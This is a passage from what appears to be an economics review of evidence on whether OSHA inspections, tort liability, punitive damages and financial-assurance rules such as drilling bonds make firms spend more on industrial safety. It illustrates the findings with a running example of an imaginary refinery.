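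Firms may have missed the savings because managers were not paying attention to safety. Mendeloff and Gray studied small manufacturing plants in the 1990s and separated injuries that OSHA's rules address, such as workers caught in machines, from those they don't, such as strains. An inspection with a penalty cut injuries the rules address by 7 percent and other injuries by 11 percent. If firms had only fixed the violations on the citation, strains would not have fallen. Mendeloff and Gray concluded that a citation makes managers take more interest in safety generally. In the first section's model, an inspection may work more by correcting managers' estimate of p, the chance of an accident, than by raising L, the loss that reaches the firm.

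Leeth's argument about the national effect is stronger. OSHA and the state agencies inspect about 1 percent of workplaces a year. If an inspection cuts injuries by 9.4 percent for five years, then about 5 percent of workplaces benefit at any time, and injuries across the country are roughly 0.5 percent lower. The true reduction is probably somewhat larger, because inspectors concentrate on workplaces with many injuries. Leeth reaches a similar total, but confusingly adds the five yearly reductions to get "a whopping 47 percent", which is 47 percent of a single year's injuries.

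This arithmetic omits firms that improve safety only because an inspector might come. Scholz and Gray estimated that OSHA's enforcement had reduced injuries at large manufacturing plants by 10 to 16 percent in total, and that over 90 percent of the improvement came from the threat of inspection. Smith replied that a 16 percent fall would be obvious in national statistics, and that such rare inspections could hardly have pushed so many firms to improve. Leeth thinks 4 percent is a generous estimate of the reduction in injuries from all of OSHA's inspection efforts.

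No one has tested larger fines by assigning them at random. Scholz and Gray estimated that raising the average penalty by 10 percent would reduce injuries by 0.9 percent. Congress raised the maximum penalties sevenfold in 1990, but Gray and Mendeloff estimated that a penalty had a smaller effect afterwards. Much else changed in the same decade, so this is weak evidence against fines, but it gives little support to the idea that OSHA's problem is simply that its fines are too small.

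### Getting more from each inspection

Agencies can inspect only a tiny share of the sites they regulate. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), by the same researchers as the federal lottery study, argues that OSHA should use machine learning to choose which ones to inspect. It estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending the same inspectors to the workplaces where a model predicted inspections would reduce injuries most. Sending them where the model predicted the most injuries would have worked nearly as well.

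An Indian experiment on pollution also showed that the choice of sites matters. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that researchers and an environmental regulator doubled the inspection rate at a random group of plants, with the extra visits assigned at random. These plants only slightly improved their compliance with emission standards. Inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have, because the regulator could identify some of the worst polluters despite having poor information about emissions. The result is consistent with that of OSHA's lottery, which drew only from workplaces that already had high injury rates.

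Publicity can spread the effect of one inspection to firms that inspectors never visit. In 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines above a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. The releases went to local newspapers and the trade press. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared what happened near workplaces with fines just above the cutoff and just below it. Firms did not know about the cutoff, so the two groups should have differed only in the publicity.

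After a press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. Inspections prompted by serious accidents also fell there, which suggests that injuries fell too. Earlier research had found that an inspection cut later violations at the inspected workplace by 28 to 48 percent. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to match the effect of one press release, at a cost of about $714,000 ($3,400 each). This estimate depends on the method used, and Johnson (2017), a draft of the same paper, gave a conservative figure of at least 40 inspections.

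Compliance improved only in areas where unions were strong. Johnson concludes that managers feared their own workers, who could use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay, since a greater fear of inspections should have improved compliance everywhere. This fits part of the sceptics' case. Leeth argues that wage premiums push employers to improve safety only when workers know the risks, and that OSHA does most good by informing them. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) notes that press releases may become less effective as unions and local newspapers decline.

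### From injuries to catastrophes

Inspectors miss many of the causes of death at work. Mendeloff examined 645 workplace deaths in California in 1976 and found that violations of safety standards had caused 13 to 19 percent of them. An inspector could have detected only half of those violations beforehand. Finding and correcting every detectable violation would therefore have prevented fewer than one in ten of the deaths.

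Rare disasters are even harder to prevent with a programme like OSHA's lottery, which selected workplaces by their injury rates. Injury data would have been a poor way to find BP's Texas City refinery, which had an excellent record on personal safety. OSHA fined BP only after the explosion there. The $21 million fine was very large for an agency whose normal penalty in a case involving a worker's death is about $5,900, but it was small compared with the damage. At the imaginary refinery in the first section, the prospect of a $21 million fine would raise yearly safety spending only from $1.8 million to $2.2 million, far short of the $13.9 million that is best for society.

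Assigning inspections by lottery could not settle whether they prevent such disasters. Suppose a refinery has a 1 percent chance of a disaster each year and inspections lower it by 9 percent, to 0.91 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 185,000 years of refinery operation in each group. With 100 refineries in each group, the trial would last about 1,850 years.

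Researchers therefore use less serious events. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) examines whether American nuclear reactors that went through longer licensing reviews were safer afterwards. Benson counted the reports that operators of 115 reactors had to file from 1984 to 2020 when, for example, a safety system failed or a reactor shut down unexpectedly. Operators filed about 0.4 percent fewer reports for a reactor whose operating-licence review took 1 percent longer. Reviews averaged 21 months for licences issued before a 1971 court ruling that made the regulator assess environmental effects more thoroughly, and 82 months for applications filed after it. That difference corresponds to 42 percent fewer reports.

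Benson does not claim that the longer reviews caused the improvement. Utilities sometimes slowed their own projects because they were short of money or expected less demand for electricity, so a long review was not always a strict one. Other signs of scrutiny had no detectable link with later safety, including the length of the earlier construction-permit review and the number of documents state governments filed in the proceedings. Benson suggests the operating-licence review may matter more because it sets operating limits for a particular reactor, whereas the main design improvements applied to every reactor at once, so comparing reactors cannot reveal them.

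The reports are also an imperfect measure, because operators write them and the events they describe are rarely serious. The typical reactor filed 97 percent fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984, a far larger change than the one associated with licensing. Benson proposes studying the most serious near misses instead, but they are so rare that even a real effect would be hard to detect.

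## Does the threat of lawsuits make firms invest in safety?

In theory, the threat of lawsuits can lead a firm to spend exactly the right amount on safety, but in most fields researchers have found no conclusive evidence that liability prevents harm or that it fails to. Little of the research covers refineries, mines or reactors, and almost none of it measures safety spending, so the closest evidence comes from studies of small aircraft, manufacturers' research budgets and chemical spills.

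### How liability should work

Tort law lets people sue whoever harmed them. A regulator decides in advance what a firm should do, but a court acts only after an accident, so the firm responds to what it expects the court to do.

Under strict liability, the owner of the imaginary refinery would pay for the $1.4 billion in harm that a disaster causes outsiders as well as its own $600 million loss, so it would spend $13.9 million a year on safety, the amount that is best for society. The court has to measure the harm but doesn't need to know how a refinery should be run.

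Under negligence, the court must also decide how much care was enough. Suppose it requires $13.9 million a year. A firm that spends this much still expects to lose $3 million a year from damage to its own business, so its total cost is $16.9 million. A firm that spends less must also pay for outsiders' losses, and its total cost is at least $23.9 million. Meeting the standard is therefore cheaper. The firm would even meet a standard of $22 million, because that would still cost less than paying for the harm. If the court sets the standard too high, the firm will therefore spend too much on safety. An essay from the Hoover Institution explains that firms may also exceed the standard they expect if they are unsure what a court will demand, since a little extra care can greatly reduce what they expect to pay.

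### When the harm doesn't reach the firm

In *The Efficacy of the Tort System and Its Alternatives*, Dewees and Trebilcock (1992) set out the conditions that must hold for lawsuits to deter harm. Victims must be able to sue without great difficulty, firms must understand what the law expects of them, and damages must equal the full social cost of the harm. Victims must also be able to trace the harm to the firm, which is easy after an explosion but hard if a plant's neighbours develop cancer 20 years after a leak.

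American medicine falls far short of these conditions. According to the Hoover essay, only one in fifteen patients injured by medical negligence receives compensation, and five-sixths of the cases in which patients are compensated show no evidence of negligence. A review cited by van Rooij and Brownlee found that only 2 to 3 percent of victims of negligent errors file a claim. The table shows how gaps like these would affect the refinery's spending under strict liability.

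| Share of outsiders' losses the firm expects to pay | Loss that reaches the firm | Yearly safety spending | Yearly chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600 million | $1.8 million | 1.7% |
| One-fifteenth | $693 million | $3.3 million | 1.4% |
| Half | $1.3 billion | $9.6 million | 0.8% |
| All | $2 billion | $13.9 million | 0.5% |

Negligence maintains safety spending better than strict liability when firms expect to pay moderately less than the losses they cause. The refinery would still meet a standard of $13.9 million if it expected to pay only 30 percent of outsiders' losses when it fell short. Below about 28 percent, ignoring the standard is cheaper, and spending drops to what it would be under strict liability.

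Courts could in principle close the gap by raising damages. If only one victim in fifteen collects, a firm that pays each successful claimant fifteen times their harm pays for all the harm it caused. This is the main economic argument for punitive damages, which are payments beyond what compensates the victim. Viscusi (2012) argues in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that, in practice, juries set them with little regard to any such principle.

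### Why so much of the evidence is about doctors

Van Rooij and Brownlee looked at reviews covering seven fields of law and found conclusive evidence of deterrence in only one, the liability of company directors to shareholders. Firms that insured their directors against shareholder lawsuits were more likely to overpay for other companies and to have to correct their accounts. These are losses to the owners rather than accidents, and the link may exist because reckless directors buy more insurance.

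The studies in the other fields were few, old or contradictory. Some governments have replaced the liability of careless drivers with no-fault insurance, under which victims claim directly from an insurer. Six studies found that fatal accidents then rose by 2 to 15 percent, while five found no effect. For environmental damage, the field closest to heavy industry, van Rooij and Brownlee could rely only on a 1992 review by Dewees and Trebilcock, who judged deterrence weakest in that field and strongest for car accidents.

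Medical malpractice has the largest and best-reviewed literature. It is easier to study than industrial disasters because hospitals record deaths and complications for many patients. American states also capped damages at different times, so researchers can compare states that changed their laws with states that didn't. A 2019 review by Agarwal and colleagues covered 37 studies, eight of which tested whether care got worse after states capped payments for pain and suffering and other non-economic harm. Six found no link, and the other two found improvements in some outcomes, such as a 6 percent fall in preventable complications of labour.

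Newer work suggests that the threat of lawsuits does improve safety. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) studied states that capped damages in the mid-2000s and found that preventable harm to hospital patients gradually became more common, compared with states that did not change their laws. The increase included harms that rarely lead to lawsuits, such as infections from intravenous lines. This suggests that hospitals put less effort into safety in general, much as a citation from an inspector seems to improve safety in general. Because the increase was gradual, studies that followed patients for only a year or two after a reform could have missed it.

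Neither result is much evidence of how refineries respond to the threat of lawsuits. Insurers usually pay a doctor's damages, and health insurers pay for the extra tests a nervous doctor orders, so liability can lead doctors to order wasteful tests, whereas a refinery pays for its own inspections. Patients are also usually ill before the doctor makes a mistake, which makes it hard to prove what caused the harm, but the cause is clear when a refinery explosion destroys a nearby house. On the other hand, a malpractice claim seldom threatens to bankrupt a hospital, while a refinery disaster could cost more than the company owns.

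### Small aircraft after 1994

American aircraft makers could once be sued over any plane they had ever built, and thousands of planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended manufacturers' liability for small planes more than 18 years old, then about two-thirds of the fleet. Lawsuits against manufacturers fell from a peak of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001.

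Liability gives a manufacturer a reason to build a safer plane, but it gives the owner, who expects compensation, less reason to be careful. Researchers normally can't separate these two effects in accident data. The 1994 law let them do so because manufacturers had designed and built the older planes many years before and couldn't change them. Any sudden change in accidents as a plane passed the age limit therefore had to come from its owner or pilot.

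In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008), Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003. About 0.7 percent of planes had an accident in a typical year, and the end of liability cut that chance by 11 percent. Planes that turned 18 in later years showed almost the same fall. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, the effect disappeared, as expected if the real law was the cause. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) reports that the final version of the paper put the fall at 13.6 percent.

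Owners seem to have become more careful once they could no longer sue. They flew less at night and retired old planes sooner. Accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather give evidence on other precautions, since the planes involved should resemble the fleet as a whole. For these planes, inspections in the year before the accident rose by 14.5 percent, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

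The estimate of lives saved is less convincing. Helland and Tabarrok calculated that an 11 percent fall in accidents would mean about 58 fewer deaths a year, which assumes that fatal accidents fell as much as the rest. But when they separated accidents by severity, only minor ones had fallen. Minor accidents were 12 percent of the total, so they would have had to almost vanish to account for the whole effect. Helland and Tabarrok thought so large a drop was implausible and put little weight on the results by severity.

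The study measured how much care owners took, not whether lawsuits had made manufacturers build safer planes. Its findings also apply poorly to a refinery's neighbours, who can do little to prevent an explosion, so compensation can hardly make them careless.

Liability can also reduce safety by making new equipment expensive. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that the small-plane industry's liability costs rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986, cutting sales of new small planes by 90 percent. Owners kept flying old planes, which raised the accident rate by an estimated 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Some pilots turned to homebuilt planes, which are more dangerous still. A similar effect could occur in any industry where owners replace machinery slowly, if courts hold new equipment to a higher standard than old.

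### Research budgets

Manufacturers that expect lawsuits have a reason to look for safer designs, so liability might raise their research spending. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared manufacturing firms with different liability costs, using data from 1980 to 1984. At the average level of liability costs, firms spent 15 percent more on research, relative to their size, than they would have with none. Higher costs went with more research and more new products at low to moderate levels, but with less at very high levels, probably because withdrawing a product or never launching it became cheaper.

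The effect appeared mainly in research on products, not on production processes. This fits the idea that product lawsuits were responsible, but it limits what the study shows about industrial accidents such as refinery explosions, which arise from the production process. The study also measured spending on research, not safety. Some of the extra money may have gone into safer products, but nobody separated it from the rest. Viscusi himself wrote in 2012 that cause and effect are difficult to untangle here, and industries with rapid technological change tend to face higher liability costs in the first place.

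Lawsuits can also discourage firms from studying their own risks. Chrysler decided that a stronger minivan door latch wasn't worth a fixed cost of $100,000 plus 50 cents a vehicle. A jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages after the victims' lawyers presented the calculation as evidence of callousness. In Viscusi's experiments, mock jurors punished a company for weighing costs against benefits even when it had valued lives as highly as the government's road safety agency did. An American firm may therefore decide that it is legally safer not to write down such a calculation. Under British safety law, firms that refuse a precaution are expected to produce much the same calculation.

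### Punitive damages and chemical spills

Viscusi (1998), in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, compared industrial accidents in the four states that then did not allow punitive damages (Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington) with those in the other states. If punitive damages deter, the four states should have had more accidents. Of about 34,000 accidents involving toxic chemicals from 1988 to 1992, the four states had 10.1 per 100,000 people, and the others had about 13.5. The four states also had fewer accidents per person that injured or killed someone. The share of plants that reported cutting their toxic discharges was 36 percent in both groups. Viscusi also found no deterrent effect after adjusting for differences such as income and industry, and he proposed abolishing punitive damages against companies in environmental and safety cases. The article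 discloses that the research was partly funded by Exxon, which a jury had ordered to pay punitive damages for the Exxon Valdez oil spill.

Two law professors replied. Eisenberg (1998), in *Measuring the Deterrent Effect of Punitive Damages*, questioned whether comparing 50 states could detect a real effect. Luban (1998), in *A Flawed Case Against Punitive Damages*, objected to judging the awards by deterrence alone, since they are meant to punish wrongdoing as well. He also doubted that national companies run their plants differently in each state. If they don't, any effect of punitive damages elsewhere would extend to their plants in Michigan, and comparing states would miss it.

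Viscusi (1998), in *Why There is No Defense of Punitive Damages*, answered that each state's figure averaged many firms over several years, so it was more reliable than 50 single observations. But only four states lacked punitive damages, and even with averaging, anything else unusual about those states could affect the result. The gap between 13.5 and 10.1 accidents is large, yet Viscusi found it wasn't statistically significant. If chance could produce a gap that large in one direction, it could also hide a sizeable deterrent effect in the other. On the refinery's curve, cutting the accident rate from 13.5 to 10.1 would take about $3 million a year in extra safety spending, so the comparison could miss a change about that large.

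Viscusi answered Luban by pointing out that job deaths and water pollution do respond to differences between states in workers' compensation and enforcement, which is good evidence that companies adjust to local conditions. Eisenberg had suggested that other state laws, such as caps on damages, might distort the comparison, and that Louisiana belonged with the four states for some kinds of case. Viscusi moved Louisiana into the group and found no deterrent effect on accidental deaths or insurance premiums.

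Viscusi and Eisenberg also disagreed about whether firms can predict punitive damages. Eisenberg and colleagues had studied nearly 3,000 trials and found the awards fairly predictable. Viscusi replied that their model explained only 12 percent of the variation in whether a jury awarded punitive damages, and that even this relied on facts a firm learns only after a trial, such as the size of the compensation. The model would therefore give no useful guidance to a manager choosing between two valves in advance. This criticism is convincing for individual decisions, but a firm doesn't need to predict each award to be deterred, as long as it expects careless decisions to lead to more of them.

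Eisenberg's most important point was that federal environmental law already regulates companies so tightly that punitive damages can add little. Viscusi agreed and saw this as another reason to abolish them. The tight regulation also means that the comparison can't show what punitive damages would do in an industry with few rules.

### The dispute over product liability

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), two economists who had helped develop the theory behind liability lawsuits, made the broadest case against using them as a safety policy. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* argued that the costs of liability exceed its benefits for many widely sold products. The legal scholars Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) defended product liability in their reply, *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*.

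Polinsky and Shavell argued that liability adds little to safety, because a firm whose product injures people will lose customers and because regulators already set standards. They cited studies of several products, including small aircraft, that found little sign that liability improved safety. Goldberg and Zipursky replied that so few studies show, at most, that the benefit is uncertain. They added that markets and regulators both leave gaps, since buyers can't avoid a hidden defect and a regulator may learn of one only after people are hurt. Their criticism of the evidence is strong because Helland and Tabarrok's aircraft study, for example, held the manufacturers' own efforts fixed, so it couldn't show whether liability changes them.

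A second possible benefit is that liability raises the price of dangerous products, so people buy fewer of them. Polinsky and Shavell accepted this but thought that prices, which also have to cover legal costs, would rise too far. The collapse in sales of small planes is consistent with their worry, though other things may have contributed.

Third, liability compensates victims. Polinsky and Shavell replied that many victims already have insurance, and that liability in effect makes people pay, through higher prices, for cover against pain and suffering that few would choose to buy. Goldberg and Zipursky pointed out that insurance leaves some victims with large losses.

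Polinsky and Shavell weighed these limited benefits against legal costs that, by their estimate, exceed what the victims receive. Goldberg and Zipursky thought this comparison left out the main purpose of the law, which is to let an injured person hold the wrongdoer to account. Luban had made a similar point about punishment. Studies of accident rates can't settle this disagreement because it is about what liability is for.

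Polinsky and Shavell's case that market pressure and regulation make lawsuits unnecessary is much weaker for hazardous plants than for products. The people who live beside a refinery may never buy its petrol, so they can't punish it by shopping elsewhere. Without lawsuits, only regulation would protect them.

### Liability in the laboratory

Experiments can measure safety investment directly. Angelova and colleagues let participants pay to protect another person from a loss under strict liability, negligence or no liability. In theory, everyone should pay under either liability rule and nobody should pay without one. Participants paid in 52 percent of decisions with no liability, 67 percent under strict liability and 71 percent under negligence. The difference between the two liability rules was small enough to be due to chance.

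Liability raised investment by 15 to 19 percentage points, while the theory predicted a rise of 100. Part of the shortfall came from participants who described themselves as risk-loving. Under strict liability with smaller losses, they invested 46 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the others. The rest is harder to explain, especially as so many participants invested when they had no financial reason to.

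An earlier experiment by Kornhauser and Schotter found that the rules did have different effects. Over 35 rounds, participants kept close to the required level of care under negligence, but under strict liability they took too much care at first and too little later. One reason for the different result may be that, although participants had to pay for the accidents they caused, no real person suffered the harm.

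Safety spending also seems to depend on how likely victims are to collect damages. Eisenberg and Engel had students play a game in which each could contribute to a shared fund or free-ride on the others, and players who were harmed could sometimes claim damages. Damages equal to the harm kept cooperation from breaking down only when claims were likely to succeed, though triple damages also worked. This agrees with the theory that a firm will take too little care if it expects to pay for only part of the harm. However, students playing for a few euros may not behave like a company setting a maintenance budget.

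### What a null result can show

Suppose a state abolishes liability for refinery accidents and the accident rate stays the same. Refineries may never have cared about lawsuits, or a regulator may already have required each of them to spend $13.9 million a year on safety. In the second case, on the curve used earlier, spending would stay at $13.9 million with or without liability, and researchers would correctly find no effect. But if the regulator later dropped its rule, a firm facing strict liability would keep spending $13.9 million, while a firm with no liability would cut its spending to $1.8 million. A null result from a heavily regulated industry therefore doesn't show what lawsuits would do in a lightly regulated one.

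The number of accidents can also stay constant while safety spending changes. If manufacturers cut their safety budgets after liability ended and customers became more careful, the two effects could cancel out. A refinery that installed a flare because it feared lawsuits is also unlikely to remove it when the legislature caps damages. Most of the research examines laws that reduced liability, so it may understate the effect of introducing liability for the first time, when firms have yet to buy such equipment.

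A null result is more informative when the study is precise enough to rule out a large effect, follows firms long enough for old equipment to wear out, and covers an industry where no regulator sets the level of safety spending. None of the industrial studies above meets all three conditions.

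## What changes when a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes?

A firm can lose no more than it owns in an accident, so a firm that could cause more damage than that has too little reason to prevent it. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. The best evidence that this matters comes from studies of two changes in American law. Oil and gas producers in Texas left less pollution behind after the state made them post bonds, and factories released more toxic waste after the Supreme Court shielded their parent companies from liability. Neither study covered disasters on the scale of a refinery explosion.

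### What the firm can lose

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an injurer with $30,000 who faces a judgment of $100,000. The injurer will treat it exactly like a judgment of $30,000. In the model from the first section, a firm under strict liability therefore minimizes

x + p(x) × min(A, H),

where A is the firm's assets, H is the total harm, and min(A, H) is the smaller of the two. At the imaginary refinery, where a disaster would do $2 billion of harm, a firm worth $600 million spends $1.8 million a year on safety instead of $13.9 million. It would spend the same with no liability at all, because the explosion destroys everything it owns before any victim can sue.

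Shavell shows that the problem is milder under negligence, because a firm that meets the standard is not liable. If the court sets the refinery's standard at $13.9 million a year, the two rules lead to the following spending.

| What the firm owns | Yearly safety spending under strict liability | Under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | nothing | nothing |
| $600 million | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
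| $1 billion | $6.9 million | $13.9 million |
| $1.5 billion | $11.0 million | $13.9 million |
| $2 billion | $13.9 million | $13.9 million |

A firm worth about half the harm it could cause already finds it cheaper to meet the standard.

Dari Mattiacci (2003) points out that the kind of precaution also matters. The model assumes that safety spending makes a disaster less likely. Suppose instead that the firm worth $600 million could build blast walls that would cut the harm from $2 billion to $1 billion. With a 1.7 percent yearly chance of disaster, the walls would save society about $17 million a year. The firm would gain nothing, because it would lose its $600 million either way.

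A judgment-proof firm may also run a plant that should not operate at all. Suppose the same refinery earns $20 million a year before safety spending and accident losses. The firm's own yearly cost is $11.8 million, so it keeps the refinery open. The yearly cost to society is $35.2 million, and even under a perfectly careful owner it would be $23.9 million, more than the refinery earns. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

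### Texas makes its drillers post bonds

An oil or gas well must be sealed with plugs at the end of its life, or it may leak methane and contaminate groundwater. Plugging earns the owner nothing. If the owner goes out of business before plugging it, the well becomes an orphan well and the state has to plug it.

In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to have a bond or similar guarantee. Under a bond, an insurer promises to pay the state up to a fixed sum if the producer doesn't meet its obligations. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based the price on whether a company could cover its environmental costs and how safely it had operated.

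Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the state's gradual introduction of the bond requirement. Each firm had to comply when it renewed its yearly licence between March 2002 and February 2003, in a month the state had assigned and the firm could not change. During that year, some producers already had bonds while otherwise similar ones did not.

Many of the smallest firms left the industry. Boomhower reports in the *Online Appendix* that the share of producers leaving rose by 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10 percent a year. Among the smallest fifth, 28 percent left that year, up from 16.5 percent the year before. Among the largest fifth, 7 percent left in both years. Output at the smallest four-fifths of firms fell by about 5 percent once they had bonds. When Boomhower repeated the test for the years just before and after, renewing a licence had no measurable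 effect on output.

Most of the production moved to other owners. In a normal year, 9 percent of the leases held by the smallest three-fifths of firms changed hands, but almost 16 percent did in the year of the rule. Among these firms' most productive leases, the share rose from 4 to 13 percent. The buyers were mainly larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower suggests that this production may have cost society more than it was worth.

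After the rule, firms leaving the industry orphaned about 3 wells a month, down from about 16. Adjusted for the number of leases the firms had held, the drop was 65 percent overall and 76 percent among smaller firms. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25 percent, and blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig.

The blowout figure comes closest to measuring process safety, but it is also the weakest. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to firms, so the estimate uses statewide totals, which other events might have affected. Comparing Texas with neighbouring Louisiana cut the estimate to 51 percent, with a margin of error from about 5 percent to nearly 100. Boomhower found that the other oil and gas rules Texas changed in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural, so they are unlikely to explain the improvement.

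Boomhower's study measured wells, violations and blowouts, not safety spending. Some of the improvement came from firms becoming more careful, and some from firms with the worst records leaving the industry. The results therefore show that an industry becomes cleaner when firms have to bear their own risks, but they are weaker evidence of how much the surviving firms raise their safety budgets.

Two-fifths of these producers took in less than about $86,000 a year, while Boomhower puts the average harm from one orphan well at about $120,000. Almost all of that harm is the risk to groundwater, which Boomhower valued using a survey of what Texans would pay to avoid contamination and a rough estimate of how often orphan wells leak. The total could be far off, but it would have to be several times too high before the smallest firms could pay for the harm from even one orphan well.

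### Hiding behind a subsidiary

A large company can make itself judgment-proof by putting a dangerous plant in a subsidiary. The law generally protects a parent company from its subsidiary's debts, as it protects ordinary shareholders. If a $10 billion company owns the refinery through a subsidiary worth $600 million, it has no more reason to spend on safety than an independent $600 million firm, unless courts can make the parent pay.

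The Superfund law of 1980 makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up, at an average cost of $43 million for the worst sites. The government claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical and $3.6 billion from the mining company Asarco, but both went bankrupt and it recovered only a fraction of the money.

Federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent counted as an operator. Some required only that the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have done so, while others required that it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. A parent can now appoint a subsidiary's directors and approve its budgets without becoming liable, as long as it doesn't run the polluting plant itself.

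The ruling changed the law only in the regions that had used the broader tests. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compares plants there with plants elsewhere from 1994 to 2003, including comparisons of plants with the same parent company. Toxic releases to the ground, the kind that Superfund cleanups target, rose by 5 to 9 percent at the affected plants, and by about 17 percent at those with publicly traded parents. Releases did not change at independent plants, which had no parent to protect, so a regional downturn or a shift in local attitudes is an unlikely explanation.

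Output and employment stayed about the same, but plants became 15 to 17 percent less likely to report modifying their production process to cut pollution, for instance by replacing equipment. Their use of cheaper measures, such as better record-keeping and maintenance schedules, did not change. These results are unusually close to evidence on safety spending, though Akey and Appel measured whether a plant made such a change, not what it cost.

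The increase came from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers, those most likely to go bankrupt. This fits the theory, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. Subsidiaries also became about one percentage point more likely to have a high-risk credit score, compared with an average of 4 percent. Parents may have left less money in them once it was safer to let them fail.

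Plants report their own releases, and about 85 percent of the records show no ground releases, so any percentage change is sensitive to the method. When Akey and Appel looked only at plants that had already been polluting the ground, they found a rise of 7.5 to 9.6 percent. The effect is therefore fairly consistent in size, but modest. Other environmental laws still applied to these plants, and most subsidiaries were solvent and expected to pay for their own cleanups.

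### Selling the danger

Companies can also pass a hazard to a firm with less to lose. Akey and Appel cite Ringleb and Wiggins, who argued in 1990 that the risk of very large liabilities leads companies to split off parts of their production. They also cite Alberini and Austin, who found in 2002 that strict liability was associated with fewer environmental accidents. Both can be true, because stricter liability can make solvent firms more careful and also give them a reason to leave the most dangerous work to small firms that couldn't pay the damages.

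Oil wells are a possible example. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas. About 8 percent changed operators in a typical year, and old wells that earned little tended to go to smaller companies. NBER's summary of the work, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), reports that wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later if their owner had sold them, and that small buyers had the worst record.

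The industry's innocent explanation is that small operators specialise in running old wells cheaply. Transferred wells kept producing similar amounts of oil and gas, which fits this explanation, but specialisation can't easily explain why idle wells stayed unplugged. Armitage and colleagues allowed for age, depth and productivity, although owners may still have sold the wells they knew to be in the worst condition.

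### From pollution to catastrophe

Both experiments concern pollution. Drillers know that each well will eventually need plugging, and factory managers know that they are burying waste. But a refinery disaster may never happen, and managers who underestimate its probability may spend too little on safety even if the firm could pay for all the harm. Increasing the amount such a firm can lose might therefore have less effect than it had in Texas.

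On the other hand, the gap between assets and harm can be far larger for a catastrophe. At a factory that might face a $43 million cleanup, the parent's protection matters only if the subsidiary is too weak to pay. An accident that did $100 billion of harm would cost more than almost any company's assets, so even a large and profitable firm would be judgment-proof. Nobody has measured how such firms respond, because laws like the Texas one rarely change for them and there are too few disasters to measure an effect.

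### Remedies, and whom they shut out

Governments can require firms to put more at stake before they are allowed to operate. These requirements are known as financial assurance, and the simplest is a minimum level of assets. To bring the refinery's safety spending up to $13.9 million under strict liability, the state would have to admit only firms worth at least $2 billion. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that this minimum is too high. A well-run refinery causes expected harm of only $10 million a year, and a smaller firm might earn many times that. The best minimum is therefore lower than the full harm, which means accepting some firms that take too little care.

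Compulsory insurance shuts out fewer firms, because a firm only has to afford the premium. Suppose the refinery must insure against the $1.4 billion of harm to outsiders. If the insurer can see how careful the firm is and prices the policy accordingly, even the firm worth $600 million will spend $13.9 million on safety, and its premium will be about $7 million a year.

If the insurer can't see how much a firm spends on safety, insurance may make things worse. Without insurance, a firm worth $1 billion could lose all of it and spends $6.9 million on safety. With insurance at a flat price, it could lose only its $600 million plant and spends $1.8 million. The insurer then has to charge about $23 million a year to cover the higher risk. Shavell concludes that a minimum asset rule may be better than requiring insurance in that case, and he notes that governments have sometimes banned liability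 insurance instead.

A bond works only if it is large enough. In Resources Radio's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, Armitage gives the example of a well that costs $50,000 to plug and has a bond of $5,000 to $10,000, so walking away is much cheaper than plugging it. *Managing Environmental Liability* used state agencies' records of what they paid to plug orphan wells and found that bonds were too small to cover the average cost in 11 of 13 states. According to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, a single $150,000 bond could cover all of an operator's wells on federal land nationwide. If an operator had 100 wells that cost $50,000 each to plug, that bond would cover 3 percent of the cost. That minimum was last in effect in 2023, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026).

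Larger bonds shut out more firms, including some that would have operated safely, because the insurer's administrative costs push the price of a bond above the expected loss. Experience in Texas suggests that this drawback can be modest when bigger firms are ready to take over. Regulators can limit it by requiring larger bonds only where the risk is higher. Utah now requires larger bonds from companies with many low-producing wells, according to EDF's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026).

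Making parent companies or lenders liable puts their assets at stake without directly barring any firm from the industry. This works best when the parents or lenders can see how the plant is run and insist on changes. Otherwise they may charge the firm more, which leaves it with less to lose, or reduce their own exposed assets. The threat of prison can deter managers whose company has no assets left to seize, though prosecution is expensive.

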